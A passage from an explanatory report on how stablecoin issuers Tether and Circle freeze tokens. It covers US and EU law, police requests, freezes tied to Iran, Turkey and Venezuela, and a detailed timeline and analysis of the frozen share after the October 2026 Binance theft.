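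The last explanation, if true, would mean the largest change for holders. The Binance case is weak evidence for it, because the US government was involved almost from the start and investigators quickly linked the theft to North Korea, which is under US sanctions. A county detective with an ordinary fraud case cannot assume that Circle would respond the same way. But when someone asks Circle to hurry, it can no longer say that it has always waited for a judge.

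### What US and European law requires

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, lets an issuer offer dollar tokens in the United States only if it is able to freeze them. The issuer must have the technology to obey any lawful order, and must obey it. The statute defines a lawful order as a final and valid requirement under federal law from a court or an authorised federal agency. The order must require a freeze or a related act such as a burn, identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review by a court or agency.

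This definition settles part of the argument about court orders, because under it a federal agency with the right powers can bind an issuer without a judge. An investigator's emailed request for help is not binding. Orders under state law, such as the ones in Wisconsin, seem to fall outside the definition, although a state court may still be able to enforce them in other ways.

The Act makes obedience to lawful orders compulsory. Tether differs from Circle mostly in its willingness to act on requests that are not lawful orders, and the Act leaves that cooperation voluntary. BlockEden.xyz (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the Act as turning Tether's voluntary cooperation into a legal mandate.

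A broader and vaguer part of the Act brings issuers under US anti-money-laundering laws and requires them to have procedures to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that break federal or state law. Its effect depends on how regulators apply it to people who, like the translator, hold tokens at their own addresses. Little would change if the rules covered only an issuer's direct customers, but if they covered every transfer, issuers would have to look for illegal payments themselves instead of waiting for someone to report them.

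Regulators were working out these details in 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, took public comments on its proposed rules until 1 May, according to CryptoSlate. Circle wrote in its April post that the Treasury was still writing its rules on financial crime. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or earlier if regulators finish their rules soon enough.

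Congress could not easily force a company in El Salvador to follow US orders, so the Act restricts what exchanges can offer. An exchange may not offer a foreign issuer's token in the United States unless the issuer can and will obey lawful orders. If an issuer fails to obey, the Treasury can declare it noncompliant and stop US platforms from trading its token. From July 2028, a foreign issuer will also need to come from a country whose rules the Treasury considers comparable, register with the Comptroller, and keep enough reserves in US institutions to serve its US customers. Tether could give up the US market, but it has to obey lawful US orders as long as it wants USDT on US exchanges.

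European Union law gives the issuer less discretion when sanctions are involved. EU sanctions regulations require the people and companies they cover to freeze the funds of anyone on the EU's own lists. MiCA, the EU's law on crypto assets, mainly concerns an issuer's licence, its reserves and its duty to redeem tokens. *USDC’s MiCA Upgrade Puts Europe at Stablecoin Center* (Brooks, 2026) reports that USDC became the first "significant" token of its type under MiCA in October 2026, which put its reserves, liquidity and redemption plans under the direct supervision of the European Banking Authority. This supervision does not determine when Circle should act on an informal police request.

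### Should an issuer wait for an order?

The best argument for discretion is that thieves can move stolen tokens in seconds, much faster than a court can act. Weeks and Kharif describe Circle's old approach as so slow that a judge's decision could come too late to matter. Freezing wrongly is also easier to fix than freezing too late, because an issuer can lift a wrong freeze the next day but cannot recall tokens that a thief has already exchanged for ether or bitcoin.

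That comparison is less favourable to discretion if the mistaken freeze lasts for months or hits a business that needs the tokens to pay its customers. Tether may also burn the frozen tokens, which nobody can undo. The company that makes the mistake usually suffers little of the harm. Daodu reports that some of the wallets issuers froze after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers, so a freeze can catch other people even when there is strong evidence of a crime.

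If an issuer waits for an order before freezing, the holder can appeal to someone other than the issuer, and the issuer has a reason to refuse requests that come without one. A company known for freezing on its own judgement will get requests from police in many countries, robbed businesses and politicians, and may find some hard to refuse. Circle has already changed its terms on gun purchases in a politically charged dispute. MEXC quotes two senators who praised the reversal, one of whom called it a victory against the use of finance for "partisan goals". The dispute was about what customers could buy with USDC, and no freeze was involved. But under Circle's terms, a breach is grounds for blocking an address, so any activity Circle bans is also a possible reason to freeze.

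A freeze based on a court order or government listing can still be a mistake. Circle had a court order when it blocked the 16 business addresses in March 2026, and a government listing when it froze the Tornado Cash addresses. A judge in a sealed case may hear only from the party that wants the freeze. The holder's protection often comes afterwards, when the holder can challenge the order and a court has to give reasons.

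Circle wants Congress to help issuers act faster by creating a safe harbour, a rule that would protect them from lawsuits if they froze tokens under defined conditions. In its April post, Circle names the GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act, a bill on crypto markets, as opportunities to write such standards into law. After Allaire's remarks in Seoul, the crypto researcher Nic Carter instead called for a specialised court "able to move at the speed of the internet", according to BlockPort. Issuers could then keep waiting for court orders but get them quickly.

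A fast court would keep the decision with a judge, but it would have to sit at all hours and would still have authority only over companies in its jurisdiction. A safe harbour would be simpler to set up, but unless its conditions were strict, it would remove one of the few reasons an issuer has to be careful. The most important condition would be a time limit. The issuer could freeze tokens on a credible report, but would have to release them after a few days if no court or authorised agency had confirmed the freeze. That would preserve most of the speed and limit how long an innocent holder could lose access on the issuer's word alone. Neither token contract has an expiry date for a freeze, so for now someone at the company would have to lift it manually.

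## How police and other agencies get an address frozen

Tether and Circle do not know who controls most of the addresses that hold their tokens. Before either company can freeze stolen tokens, somebody has to find the address that holds them, link it to the theft and ask for a freeze. Police and other agencies do much of this work, often with help from companies that analyse blockchains, and it can stall at any step.

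| Step | Who does it | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A victim, bank, exchange or analyst | A victim may not notice the fraud for months |
| Tracing | Investigators and analysis companies | The tokens may have passed through many addresses |
| Attribution | Investigators and analysis companies | Nothing may connect the address to a name |
| Request | An agency, prosecutor or court | The issuer may insist on a court order |
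| Check and freeze | The issuer | The issuer may reply slowly or doubt the evidence |

### A fraud case from tip to seizure

A large seizure in the Eastern District of North Carolina began with one victim's tip. According to *U.S. Attorney's Office EDNC Announces Seizure of $61 Million*, scammers gained people's trust by pretending to be in love with them, then steered them to fake trading sites that showed large invented profits. When victims tried to withdraw money, the scammers demanded a "tax" or "fee" first.

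The victim contacted the tip line of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a US federal agency. HSI agents and analysts in Raleigh followed the money through a series of wallets. The scammers had moved it quickly to hide where it came from, but several of the wallets still held large amounts of victims' money. In February 2026 the office announced that agents had seized more than $61 million in USDT. The Justice Department and HSI thanked Tether for helping to transfer it.

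The first victim's tokens may have been only a small part of that sum. A freeze applies to whatever tokens are still at an address when the issuer acts, so investigators gain most by finding addresses where criminals let money build up.

Companies can also start a case. In 2023 Tether and the exchange OKX spent months analysing money linked to a human trafficking syndicate in Southeast Asia and told US agencies where it was. The Secret Service then requested a freeze, and Tether voluntarily froze about $225 million, according to Blockworks' *Tether says it froze $225M in USDT following DOJ collaboration*. Tether had helped produce the evidence behind a request it granted, and the Secret Service was the only outside check at that stage.

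Banks contribute by filing reports of suspicious activity with the US Treasury. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, issued an alert in May 2026 on money linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the country's armed forces. It asked financial institutions to put a particular code in any related report, which makes them easier for investigators to find. Members of the public can report scams on Chainabuse, a website run by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs.

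### Linking an address to a person or group

Tracing tokens means following them from one address to the next, which can take a lot of work. The Department of Justice later filed a court complaint over more than $225.3 million, apparently the same money that Tether froze in 2023. The department alleged that the addresses belonged to a laundering network that had made hundreds of thousands of transactions.

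Attribution means finding out who controls an address, which the blockchain alone rarely shows. Investigators may get a name from an exchange, as they could with the translator. When Tether froze about $131 million at four addresses in July 2026, an analyst known as Specter linked the addresses to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and central bank. Specter also traced most of the money to withdrawals from the payment company DTC Pay and the exchange Bitso, according to The Block's *US Treasury freezes over $130 million tied to Iran-linked crypto wallets*. Such companies may have records of who made the withdrawals.

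Leaked documents can also connect a holder to its tokens. The analysis company Elliptic used leaked documents and its own research to show that Iran's central bank had bought more than $500 million in dollar tokens. Bloomberg's *Iran Turns to Crypto Assets to Offset Rial Crisis, Report Says* (2026) reports that the bank bought USDT twice, in April and May 2025.

Other attributions rely on how an address behaves. Tether froze two more Iran-linked wallets in April 2026, and the analysis company Chainalysis found that they had behaved like known Revolutionary Guards addresses. They had moved tens of millions of dollars at a time, often to private wallets, according to BeInCrypto's *US Officials Freeze $344 Million in Tether’s USDT Linked to Iran*. Such behavior is weaker evidence than a document or an exchange's records, because a large trading firm might move money similarly. It can support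 an attribution but would be a poor basis for a freeze on its own.

Governments sometimes act against networks that private analysts find. TRM Labs uncovered a network that included the exchanges Zedcex and Zedxion, and attributed to it about $1 billion in dollar-token flows linked to the Revolutionary Guards. The US government sanctioned both exchanges in January 2026, according to American Banker's *What Iran's Hormuz toll and romance scams have in common*. If police, exchanges and issuers all rely on the same company's analysis, one mistaken attribution could mislead all of them.

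### What the issuer receives and checks

Once investigators have an address, they take it to the issuer. US agencies serve seizure warrants on Tether's compliance department, according to *Seizure of Frozen USDT for Forfeiture*, a page by a criminal defence firm in Tampa. The department also receives requests for mutual legal assistance, the formal process through which one country asks another for help with a case. An agency can send an ordinary request too.

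Tether has described its own checks only briefly. Sandmark's *Tether Works with Turkiye to Freeze Assets of Accused Illegal Bettor* (2026) quotes what Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, told Bloomberg about a Turkish request: "they provided some information, we looked at the information and we acted". Ardoino added that Tether deals with the US Justice Department and the FBI in the same way.

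Tether appears to review the evidence before it acts, but it's unclear how strong that evidence has to be. Tether has little chance to hear the holder's side before freezing the tokens, since a warning would let the holder move them.

### Tether's standing arrangements with police

Tether has worked directly with US agencies for years. In late 2023, it wrote to two congressional committees that it had helped the Justice Department, the Secret Service and the FBI freeze 326 wallets containing 435 million USDT, according to Coinlive. It also wrote that it had brought the Secret Service onto its platform and was doing the same for the FBI. This may make requests quicker, but only Tether can freeze the tokens.

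In March 2025, Tether worked with the Secret Service to freeze $23 million linked to Garantex, an exchange under US sanctions. By July, it had helped US agencies freeze more than 2,380 wallets, according to The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026).

In *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement*, yyctrader reports that in April 2026 Tether counted more than 2,300 cases worldwide, about half of them (over 1,200) with US agencies. One case can involve many wallets, so the number of wallets is higher.

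Tether also works with a growing number of agencies. It was working with more than 310 agencies in 62 jurisdictions in January 2026, and with more than 340 in 65 countries in April. By November it was working with more than 360 in 73 countries, according to 채's *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동* (2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. All these figures come from Tether and count the cases in which it helped, so they don't show how often it refuses a request.

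For two years from September 2024, Tether also ran the T3 Financial Crime Unit with TRM Labs and Tron, the blockchain that carries much of the USDT in circulation. In its first year, the unit froze more than $300 million across 23 jurisdictions, according to Noda's *Tether's $4.2B Global Freeze Network*, a blog post from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz. Illegal goods and services made up 39% of its cases. The unit also froze $19 million linked to Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group.

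The partners quietly closed T3 in late August 2026, after it had frozen more than $450 million. 채's *테더·트론 T3 범죄단속반, 4억 5,000만 달러 동결하고도 8월 말 조용히 해체됐다* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that slow replies and poor coordination had hampered the unit. The partners had both tracing tools and the power to freeze USDT, so a request can evidently stall even when nobody is waiting for a court. Most of Tether's freezes took place outside T3, whose total was about 6% of the more than $7 billion that Tether reported overall in November.

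That month Tether and Tron announced the Digital Crime Task Force, a new unit with Chainalysis that aims to block criminals' USDT before anyone reports a crime. If it works, it could stop thefts that police would otherwise hear about too late. But each case would start with an analyst's suspicion instead of a victim's complaint, and Tether would have to decide how much suspicion is enough to block the funds.

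TRM Labs separately runs the Beacon Network, which alerts exchanges and other companies to suspicious funds. TRM says the network aims to block "illicit cashouts", meaning attempts to turn criminal proceeds into ordinary money. An exchange that gets an alert can hold tokens that arrive in a customer's account, but it cannot stop tokens in self-custody, so an alert does not replace a freeze.

### Three large freezes

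Three freezes in early 2026 varied in who requested them and in how much the public could learn about the legal basis.

| Freeze | Who asked | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| $344 million at two addresses, April 2026 | OFAC, the US sanctions office, with US law enforcement | US sanctions on Iran |
| About $544 million in a Turkish gambling case, announced in January 2026 | Istanbul's chief public prosecutor | Reportedly new Turkish powers to seize assets |
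| $182 million at five addresses, January 2026 | An agency that Tether did not name | A "formal request", with no published order |

#### Iran's central bank

The $344 million freeze has the clearest legal basis. OFAC added the two addresses to its sanctions list on 24 April and linked them to Iran's central bank. CoinGeek reports that OFAC also asked Tether to freeze them. Crowdfund Insider's *OFAC Sanctions Cryptocurrency Addresses Linked to Central Bank of Iran, Freezes $344M* (2026), which draws on TRM's analysis, says the listing triggered the freeze. But Tether had announced the freeze the day before the listing, without mentioning Iran, and cited only information from US authorities about "unlawful conduct".

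The order of events matters because a public listing warns the holder. In this case, the holder had no time to react to the listing. The two addresses had accumulated about $370 million, according to Crowdfund Insider, so roughly 93% of it was still there when Tether froze them. The July freeze also came first, and Specter noticed it minutes before Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the sanctions. A private request before a public listing also answers one of Tether's objections from 2022, that a freeze can alert suspects, because the issuer can block the money before the suspects know that anyone has found it.

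#### The Turkish gambling case

On 30 January 2026, Istanbul prosecutors announced a freeze of €460 million in assets belonging to Veysel Sahin, whom they accuse of running illegal betting sites and laundering the profits. The prosecutors said only that they had contacted a "global company", according to DL News. Tether's role became widely known in February, when Ardoino discussed the request with Bloomberg.

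Accounts of the legal basis are less reliable. Stablecoin Insider's *Tether's Role in Turkish Asset Freeze Revealed* describes the case as the first use of new Turkish laws that allow direct seizures in gambling and money-laundering cases. Noda writes that Tether froze the money within hours, without waiting for a court order. Both accounts could be true if the new laws let prosecutors act before a judge does. Ardoino said Tether had acted with respect for Turkey's laws, but Tether is based in El Salvador, so its cooperation was probably voluntary.

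Ardoino's comparison with the FBI is also a reason for caution. Tether now works with agencies in 73 countries, and their courts and police are not equally independent. If Tether treats all their requests alike, it could freeze an address because of a politically motivated accusation.

#### The suspected Venezuelan money

Tether froze $182 million at five Tron addresses on 11 January 2026. Each held between about $12 million and $50 million. Tether told The Block that it had received a formal request from a law enforcement agency, which it did not name, and that the agency had worked on the case for several months. Noda says Tether coordinated the freeze with the US Justice Department and the FBI.

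Many accounts connect this money to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, and Elem and Talmon list it as a PDVSA freeze, but the evidence is thin. That weekend, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that PDVSA had begun demanding payment in USDT in 2020, and that as much as 80% of the country's oil revenue now arrived that way. Gizmodo's *Tether freezes $182 million in stablecoins* (2026) covered the two stories together but noted that it was unclear whether the frozen money was connected to sanctions evasion. The Blind Spot's *Tether faces its Euroclear moment* also describes Venezuelan ownership as suspected but not officially confirmed. Tether's statement did not mention Venezuela. The timing of the two stories may explain much of the association.

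### The complaints against Circle

In January 2026, New York prosecutors complained to US senators that Circle had refused to freeze USDC without a court order, ICIJ reports. Scott Simons, a police detective in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, told ICIJ about more than a dozen cases around the country. In some, Circle had declined a police request, and in others investigators got a court order too late to stop the money.

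Circle refuses requests because it argues that waiting for lawful process protects holders, but waiting does not help a victim whose tokens have already moved. Simons's examples do not show how often this happens, because nobody has published the total number of requests to Circle. The complaints also predate Circle's freeze after the Binance theft.

Circle keeps earning interest on the reserve behind frozen tokens, so the New York prosecutors also accused it of having a financial motive to freeze stolen money and not return it. Circle had at least 119 million USDC frozen when ICIJ reported on the dispute. At the annual rate of roughly 3.6% that Circle earned on its reserve in the third quarter of 2026, the reserve behind those tokens would earn about $4 million a year. That is tiny compared with Circle's revenue, so the motive exists but was probably too small to explain the company's policy.

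Wisconsin prosecutors filed a criminal complaint charging Circle with one misdemeanour. Karen Greenway, a former FBI agent, told ICIJ that it was highly unusual for a state prosecutor to charge a major financial firm. The victim in the case had met a scammer through an unsolicited text message and put part of his savings into a fake investment platform.

The Wisconsin charge concerns only the later warrant to replace the frozen tokens, not the freeze itself. Circle asked the court to dismiss the complaint as meritless, and said prosecutors had not engaged with its efforts to find another way to compensate the victim. Thomas Binger, the prosecutor, said more generally that the authorities' tools were "not keeping up with the tools the criminals are using".

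### The dispute over Iran's use of USDT

Tether's critics in the US Senate say it freezes too little. In June 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, demanded records from Tether about its use by sanctioned groups, according to his office's *Blumenthal Probes Tether On Its Role in Iranian Shadow Banking*. In September he released a report by the subcommittee's Democratic investigators, which called USDT a "significant financial lifeline" for Iran.

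The investigators examined 846 wallets that governments had sanctioned or tried to seize because of links to Iran and its allies. 84% of them had used USDT exclusively or almost exclusively, according to *Blumenthal Releases PSI Report Detailing how Lutnick-Linked Crypto Firm Tether Props Up* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The investigators concluded that before 2024 Tether had not consistently frozen wallets designated by counter-terrorism agencies, and that it still failed to block clearly illicit wallets on its own initiative. In their view, this encouraged groups such as Hamas to move from bitcoin to USDT. Blumenthal asked the Treasury and the Justice Department to investigate.

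Tether replied that it had helped freeze nearly $550 million in Iran-linked USDT in 2026 (Shah, 2026, *Tether USDT aids Iran funding, Senate report says*). The April and July freezes would account for about $475 million of this. Ardoino said USDT was "not a haven for sanctioned actors, terrorist organizations or criminal networks".

The 84% figure probably overstates how heavily Iran relies on USDT. Governments have more reason to target wallets whose contents an issuer can freeze, so USDT is likely to be more common in a sample of targeted wallets than in Iran's crypto holdings as a whole. The figure is also a share of wallets, not of money. Still, the central bank's purchases and the size of the freezes leave little doubt that USDT was important to Iran.

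*Use by Iranian regime of Tether crypto 'rampant'* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that the $550 million was in wallets that US authorities had identified. Tether can fairly cite these freezes as evidence that it now cooperates when the US government names an address. But its reply does not settle the investigators' complaint, because they wanted Tether to find such addresses without being told. That would mean more freezes based on Tether's own attributions and fewer based on a government's.

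## How fast a freeze takes effect, and the Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft ever according to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). Tether and Circle began freezing the stolen USDT and USDC within an hour, and issuers and others stopped a little under half of the money. They could not stop more because the thieves had already sold some of the dollar tokens, and much of the rest was in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

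### The parts of the delay

The freeze delay is the time from the event that justifies a freeze, such as a theft, until the freeze takes effect on the blockchain. It has five parts.

| Part | What has to happen | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody sees that a crime has taken place | Minutes for an exchange, months for some fraud victims |
| Attributing | Somebody links an address to the crime | Minutes if the tokens have moved once, months if they have moved many times |
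| Deciding | The issuer accepts or refuses the request | Minutes, or days and longer if it waits for a court |
| Signing | The issuer's key holders approve the freeze | Seconds to tens of minutes |
| Confirming | The network adds the freeze to the blockchain | Seconds |

Confirming the transaction is the only step of a freeze that is reliably short. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a freeze applies as soon as a block includes it. The time needed for signing depends on how quickly the key holders respond. On Tron, up to 44 minutes have passed between the two approvals that a Tether freeze needs.

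How soon a crime is noticed depends mostly on the type of crime. Many people watch the large wallets of exchanges, so a theft from one of these wallets can be noticed within minutes. A fraud victim may take months to realize they have been defrauded.

Linking an address to a theft is quick when the tokens go straight there from an exchange's known address, because anybody can see the transfer. The issuer doesn't need the thief's name to freeze the tokens. Tether and Circle froze addresses in the Binance case days before the FBI publicly blamed North Korea.

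The issuer has more control over the decision to freeze than over any other step, and that decision can take minutes or use up all the available time. If Circle follows its stated policy of acting only when legally compelled, the delay includes the time a court or agency takes to issue an order.

Exchanges also take time to decide. After a theft from the South Korean exchange Upbit in November 2025, Upbit and the police asked Binance to freeze about 470 million won of stolen tokens they had traced to its platform. CryptoPotato's *Binance Criticized Over Limited Response to Upbit Hack* cites a report by the broadcaster KBS that Binance froze only about 80 million won, or 17%, and confirmed this some 15 hours after the request. Binance had said it needed to check the facts further, and it told CryptoPotato that reports of a delayed or partial response were inaccurate. In the October 2026 theft,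 Binance was the victim and needed other companies to decide quickly.

### How much of the money a freeze can catch

A delay matters only if the money moves in the meantime, and an issuer can freeze only its own tokens. The frozen share, the part of the money at issue that a freeze stops, is therefore the product of two fractions:

frozen share = part held in issuers' tokens × part of those tokens still in place when the freeze lands

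Suppose a thief steals $600 in USDT and $400 in ether, then sells $150 of the USDT before Tether freezes the rest. USDT made up 60% of the stolen money and the thief still held 75% of it, so Tether froze 60% × 75% = 45% of the total. An instant freeze would have stopped 60%. If the thief had taken only ether, Tether could not have frozen any of it, however fast it acted.

"In place" here means at an address the issuer can link to the thief. The $150 of USDT that the thief sold still exists, and Tether could freeze it at the buyer's address. But the buyer may have paid a fair price without knowing where the tokens came from, so the freeze would move the loss from the victim of the theft to the buyer.

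The rule also implies that halving the delay before a freeze does nothing for a victim whose ether was stolen, and little for one whose stolen USDT has sat untouched for a month.

### The first hour of the Binance theft

Binance published a report on the theft on 3 November, which Chowdhary (2026) summarises in *Inside the hour that froze $2.3 billion*. According to that summary, the attackers used an employee's computer and Binance's internal AI tool on 20 October to reach two engineers who worked on the company's wallets. Nine days later they got into the system that signs withdrawals. The report does not establish that an AI model planned or carried out the theft on its own.

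The transfers carried valid signatures, so the blockchains accepted them like any other payment. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* puts the theft at about $6.36 billion, from wallets on ten blockchains.

The timeline below combines the reconstruction in Chowdhary's article with TRM's times, as given in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). All times are in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York that day.

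| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | The thieves begin emptying Binance's wallets |
| 20:24 | They carry out the main sweep |
| 20:38 | Taylor Monahan, a researcher at the security group SEAL, contacts Tether |
| 21:01 | Tether freezes 971.1 million USDT at the main receiving address |
| 21:04 | Circle freezes 823 million USDC |
| 21:15 | Binance says publicly that it is looking into a "potential security issue" |
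| 22:01 | Ripple freezes 40.5 million of its dollar token, RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial freezes 27.8 million of its dollar token, USD1 |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's Security Council moves ether and other tokens out of the thieves' reach |

Tether's first freeze came 37 minutes after the main sweep and 56 minutes after the first withdrawals. Of those 56 minutes, 33 passed before Monahan's message. That left Tether 23 minutes to check the address, decide, collect its signatures and get the freeze onto the blockchain. So noticing the theft took longer than responding to it, even though the victim was the world's largest exchange and the sums were very large. The exact split is uncertain, because Binance and the US government also asked for freezes and may have contacted the issuers at other times.

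Chainalysis gives slightly different times. It says the money began leaving around 20:20 and the freezes started "by" 21:14, about 15 minutes after TRM's time for Tether. TRM's times are probably more reliable for the first freezes, since TRM gives a specific amount for each one.

The theft also continued after the freezes began. The newsletter article *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) lists six further sweeps of money arriving at a compromised Binance wallet, the last at 23:56. The freeze delay started again with each batch. At 22:26 World Liberty Financial froze the USD1 still in the compromised wallet, which blocked Binance's own tokens but also kept the thieves from taking them.

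Arbitrum's Security Council was the slowest to act, three hours after Tether. The network's ether cannot be frozen in the way USDT can, and Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) explains that nine of the council's 12 members had to sign. They temporarily replaced the software that relays transactions into Arbitrum, which let them recover 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB (the network's own token), together worth about $30 million, without the thieves' key. The council had used the same power in April against whoever robbed the crypto service KelpDAO. Its slower response fits Elem and Talmon's expectation that a power works faster when fewer people hold it, though one night is little evidence.

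### What the issuers caught and what got away

TRM counted about $2.7 billion frozen by 00:30, which is 42% of what the thieves took. The amounts in its count add up as follows:

| Frozen by | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tether | About $1,770 million |
| Circle | About $825 million |
| Ripple | $40.5 million |
| World Liberty Financial | $27.8 million |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | About $30 million |

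The four issuers therefore froze about $2.66 billion in dollar tokens. Novaknown also lists about $730 million in dollar tokens that the thieves had sold or moved out of reach before anyone froze them. Together these come to roughly $3.4 billion, or 53% of the haul. The issuers froze about 78% of that, which is a little under 42% of the haul (53% × 78%). The council's $30 million makes up the remainder.

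These fractions are rough, since some stolen dollar tokens may be missing from both lists. Even if every issuer had frozen its tokens the moment they left Binance, about 47% of the money would still have got away.

Most of that was in the two largest native coins. TRM Labs reports that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion, which Novaknown breaks down into more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin. Part of the ether came from selling stolen dollar tokens. About $1.26 billion more was in other assets, including 233 million XRP worth about $296 million. Ripple could block its own dollar token that night, but it has no power to freeze XRP, the native coin of a blockchain closely associated with the company.

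Ripple's dollar token, RLUSD, also provides some evidence on speed. The thieves had sold 48 million RLUSD before Ripple froze the remaining 40.5 million, which was 46% of the total. Tether started freezing USDT an hour earlier, and about 72% of that was still in place. This is what one would expect if an hour's delay mattered, and both cases involve the same thieves on the same night. But the comparison isn't clean, because 48 million tokens are quicker to sell than a billion.

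### Why the published counts differ

| Count | Frozen | Taken | Frozen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, 30 October, 00:30 | $2.7 billion | $6.36 billion | 42% |
| Chainalysis, about 30 October | $2.8 billion | $6.4 billion | 44% |
| Binance, 30 October, 19:33 | $3 billion | $6.3 billion | 48% |
| Binance, 3 November | $2.85 billion | $6.34 billion | 45% |
| Elliptic, reported 5 November | About $2.8 billion | $6.43 billion | 44% |

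The totals differ partly because the counts stopped at different times. Binance had counted only $2.54 billion at 23:35 on the first night, according to Novaknown. The counts also cover different freezes. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) describes Binance's $3 billion figure as a combined total for work by issuers, law enforcement, analysis companies and others. The later figure of $2.85 billion covers money "frozen or intercepted", according to EconoTimes' *Binance Says Oct. 29 Breach Affected $6.34 Billion in Digital Assets* (2026). The later figure may be lower because prices fell, Binance had rounded the first figure up, or issuers released addresses they had frozen by mistake.

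There are three figures for the amount Tether froze. The 971 million USDT was at the main address that received stolen tokens. Ardoino announced a total of 1.567 billion about 25 minutes later, and TRM's count had reached 1.77 billion by half past midnight. Reports that Tether froze $975.1 million probably described only the first freeze, because that amount is so close to the main address's balance. Chowdhary treats those reports as an unresolved conflict with Ardoino's total.

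The figures for Circle are further apart. TRM counted 823 million USDC frozen at 21:04 and another 1.56 million later that night, which matches what Allaire announced. Almost four weeks later, Weeks and Kharif wrote in Bloomberg that Circle froze $1.1 billion as the theft was unfolding, about $275 million more than TRM counted. The US government's forfeiture action of 23 November, two days before their article appeared, also concerned more than $1.1 billion in USDC, so Bloomberg's figure probably includes USDC that Circle froze in the following days or weeks. The $823 million is a better measure of how fast Circle acted than the $1.1 billion, which is better used as the total it has frozen.

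Some figures from the first night seem to have been wrong. Binance's co-founder Yi He said that Ripple had frozen roughly $200 million, according to AsiaOne's *Binance says $3.2b in assets frozen as it probes security incident* (2026). TRM puts the amount Ripple froze at about a fifth of that.

The amount taken is uncertain too. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, put the theft at up to $5.5 billion that evening and explained that a higher total from the analysis company Arkham was inflated because it valued hard-to-sell tokens at listed prices, which the thieves would not get. Chainalysis first estimated the theft at $5.912 billion, according to *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (EconoTimes, 2026), and later settled on about $6.4 billion. As *Binance Puts Breach Impact at $6.3 Billion, Including Frozen Assets* (EconoTimes, 2026)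 points out, the totals include frozen assets, so none of them measures the final loss.

None of this changes the frozen share much, since every count from the first night onward puts it between about 40% and 48%. Most of the freezing happened early. Ari Redbord, TRM's head of policy, said that Tether and Circle had blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). That is 84% of the $2.85 billion frozen total that Binance reported five days later. Redbord said that recovering more would depend on finding the money at exchanges in time for authorities to secure it.

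### Where the frozen tokens are now

The freezes did not return anything to Binance, and what happens to the tokens now depends partly on the court cases in the United States and Abu Dhabi.

Tether could also burn the stolen USDT and reissue it. Basis Desk reports that Tether had returned about $1.2 billion this way after earlier incidents. The ether and ARB from Arbitrum went to a holding address, and on 5 November ARB holders and legal authorities still had to decide what to do with them.

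Binance's customers do not have to wait for the dispute over the frozen tokens to be settled. The exchange promised to cover the loss itself, and EconoTimes reports that it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. The dispute therefore mainly affects how much of the loss Binance recovers.

### What it cost the thieves to leave dollar tokens

Chainalysis found that the thieves set aside about $500 million in dollar tokens to exchange for assets that nobody could freeze. Over nearly 20 minutes they sold $325 million of these tokens for ether worth $285 million, a loss of $40 million, or about 12%. The other $175 million was frozen, according to the crypto research regulation lab. The thieves ended up with 57% of the original $500 million.

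The price of the ether supports this. Novaknown reports that the thieves received about 122,300 ether, so they paid around $2,650 each when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350.

The sales ran at about $16 million a minute and ended about ten minutes before the thieves tried to move the remaining $175 million. The freezes came after that, so freezing ten minutes sooner would have saved none of the $325 million. Saving most of it would have taken a freeze about half an hour sooner, at around 20:31 if Tether's first freeze at 21:01 is a fair guide to the timing. That is seven minutes before Monahan's message, so a faster decision by Tether would not have been enough unless somebody had also noticed the theft sooner.

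The 12% is better understood as the cost of selling hundreds of millions of dollars in minutes than as the market's price for escaping a freeze. Crypto Research Regulation Lab cautions that it reflects the thieves' hurry, the size of the trade and the risk to whoever dealt with them, as well as the threat of a freeze. A person who sold $1,000 of USDT for ether on an ordinary afternoon would lose a tiny fraction of that percentage.

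Selling at a 12% loss still made sense for the thieves. If they thought a freeze had probability *p*, holding the tokens would leave them with an average of 1 − *p* of their value, while selling left them with 88%. Selling was better whenever *p* was above 12%, and after a theft of this size a freeze was close to certain.

The total cost of bad prices was higher, because the thieves made other trades. Bitquery's analysis of each trade, which Novaknown summarises, puts their losses at about $119 million, less than 2% of the whole haul. Traders and bots that profited from the price gaps made $59.9 million of this, the operators who assemble blocks made $29.5 million, and people who had deposited assets in trading pools made $20.2 million. The firms that took the thieves' orders kept only about $6.7 million. So the thieves lost money because of the threat of a freeze, but it went to third parties,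 not to Binance.

EconoTimes reports that within two days, Chainalysis saw people linked to the theft exchanging Tron's native coin for dollar tokens, which put those funds back within an issuer's reach. The part of a haul that an issuer can freeze can therefore rise again after the first night, and investigators who keep following the money may get another chance to have it frozen.

### Bybit, Drift and Bitget

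Novaknown argues that Binance's losses were easier to stop because so much of the money was in tokens that have an issuer, rather than because of the response to the theft. Three earlier thefts from crypto companies support part of this argument.

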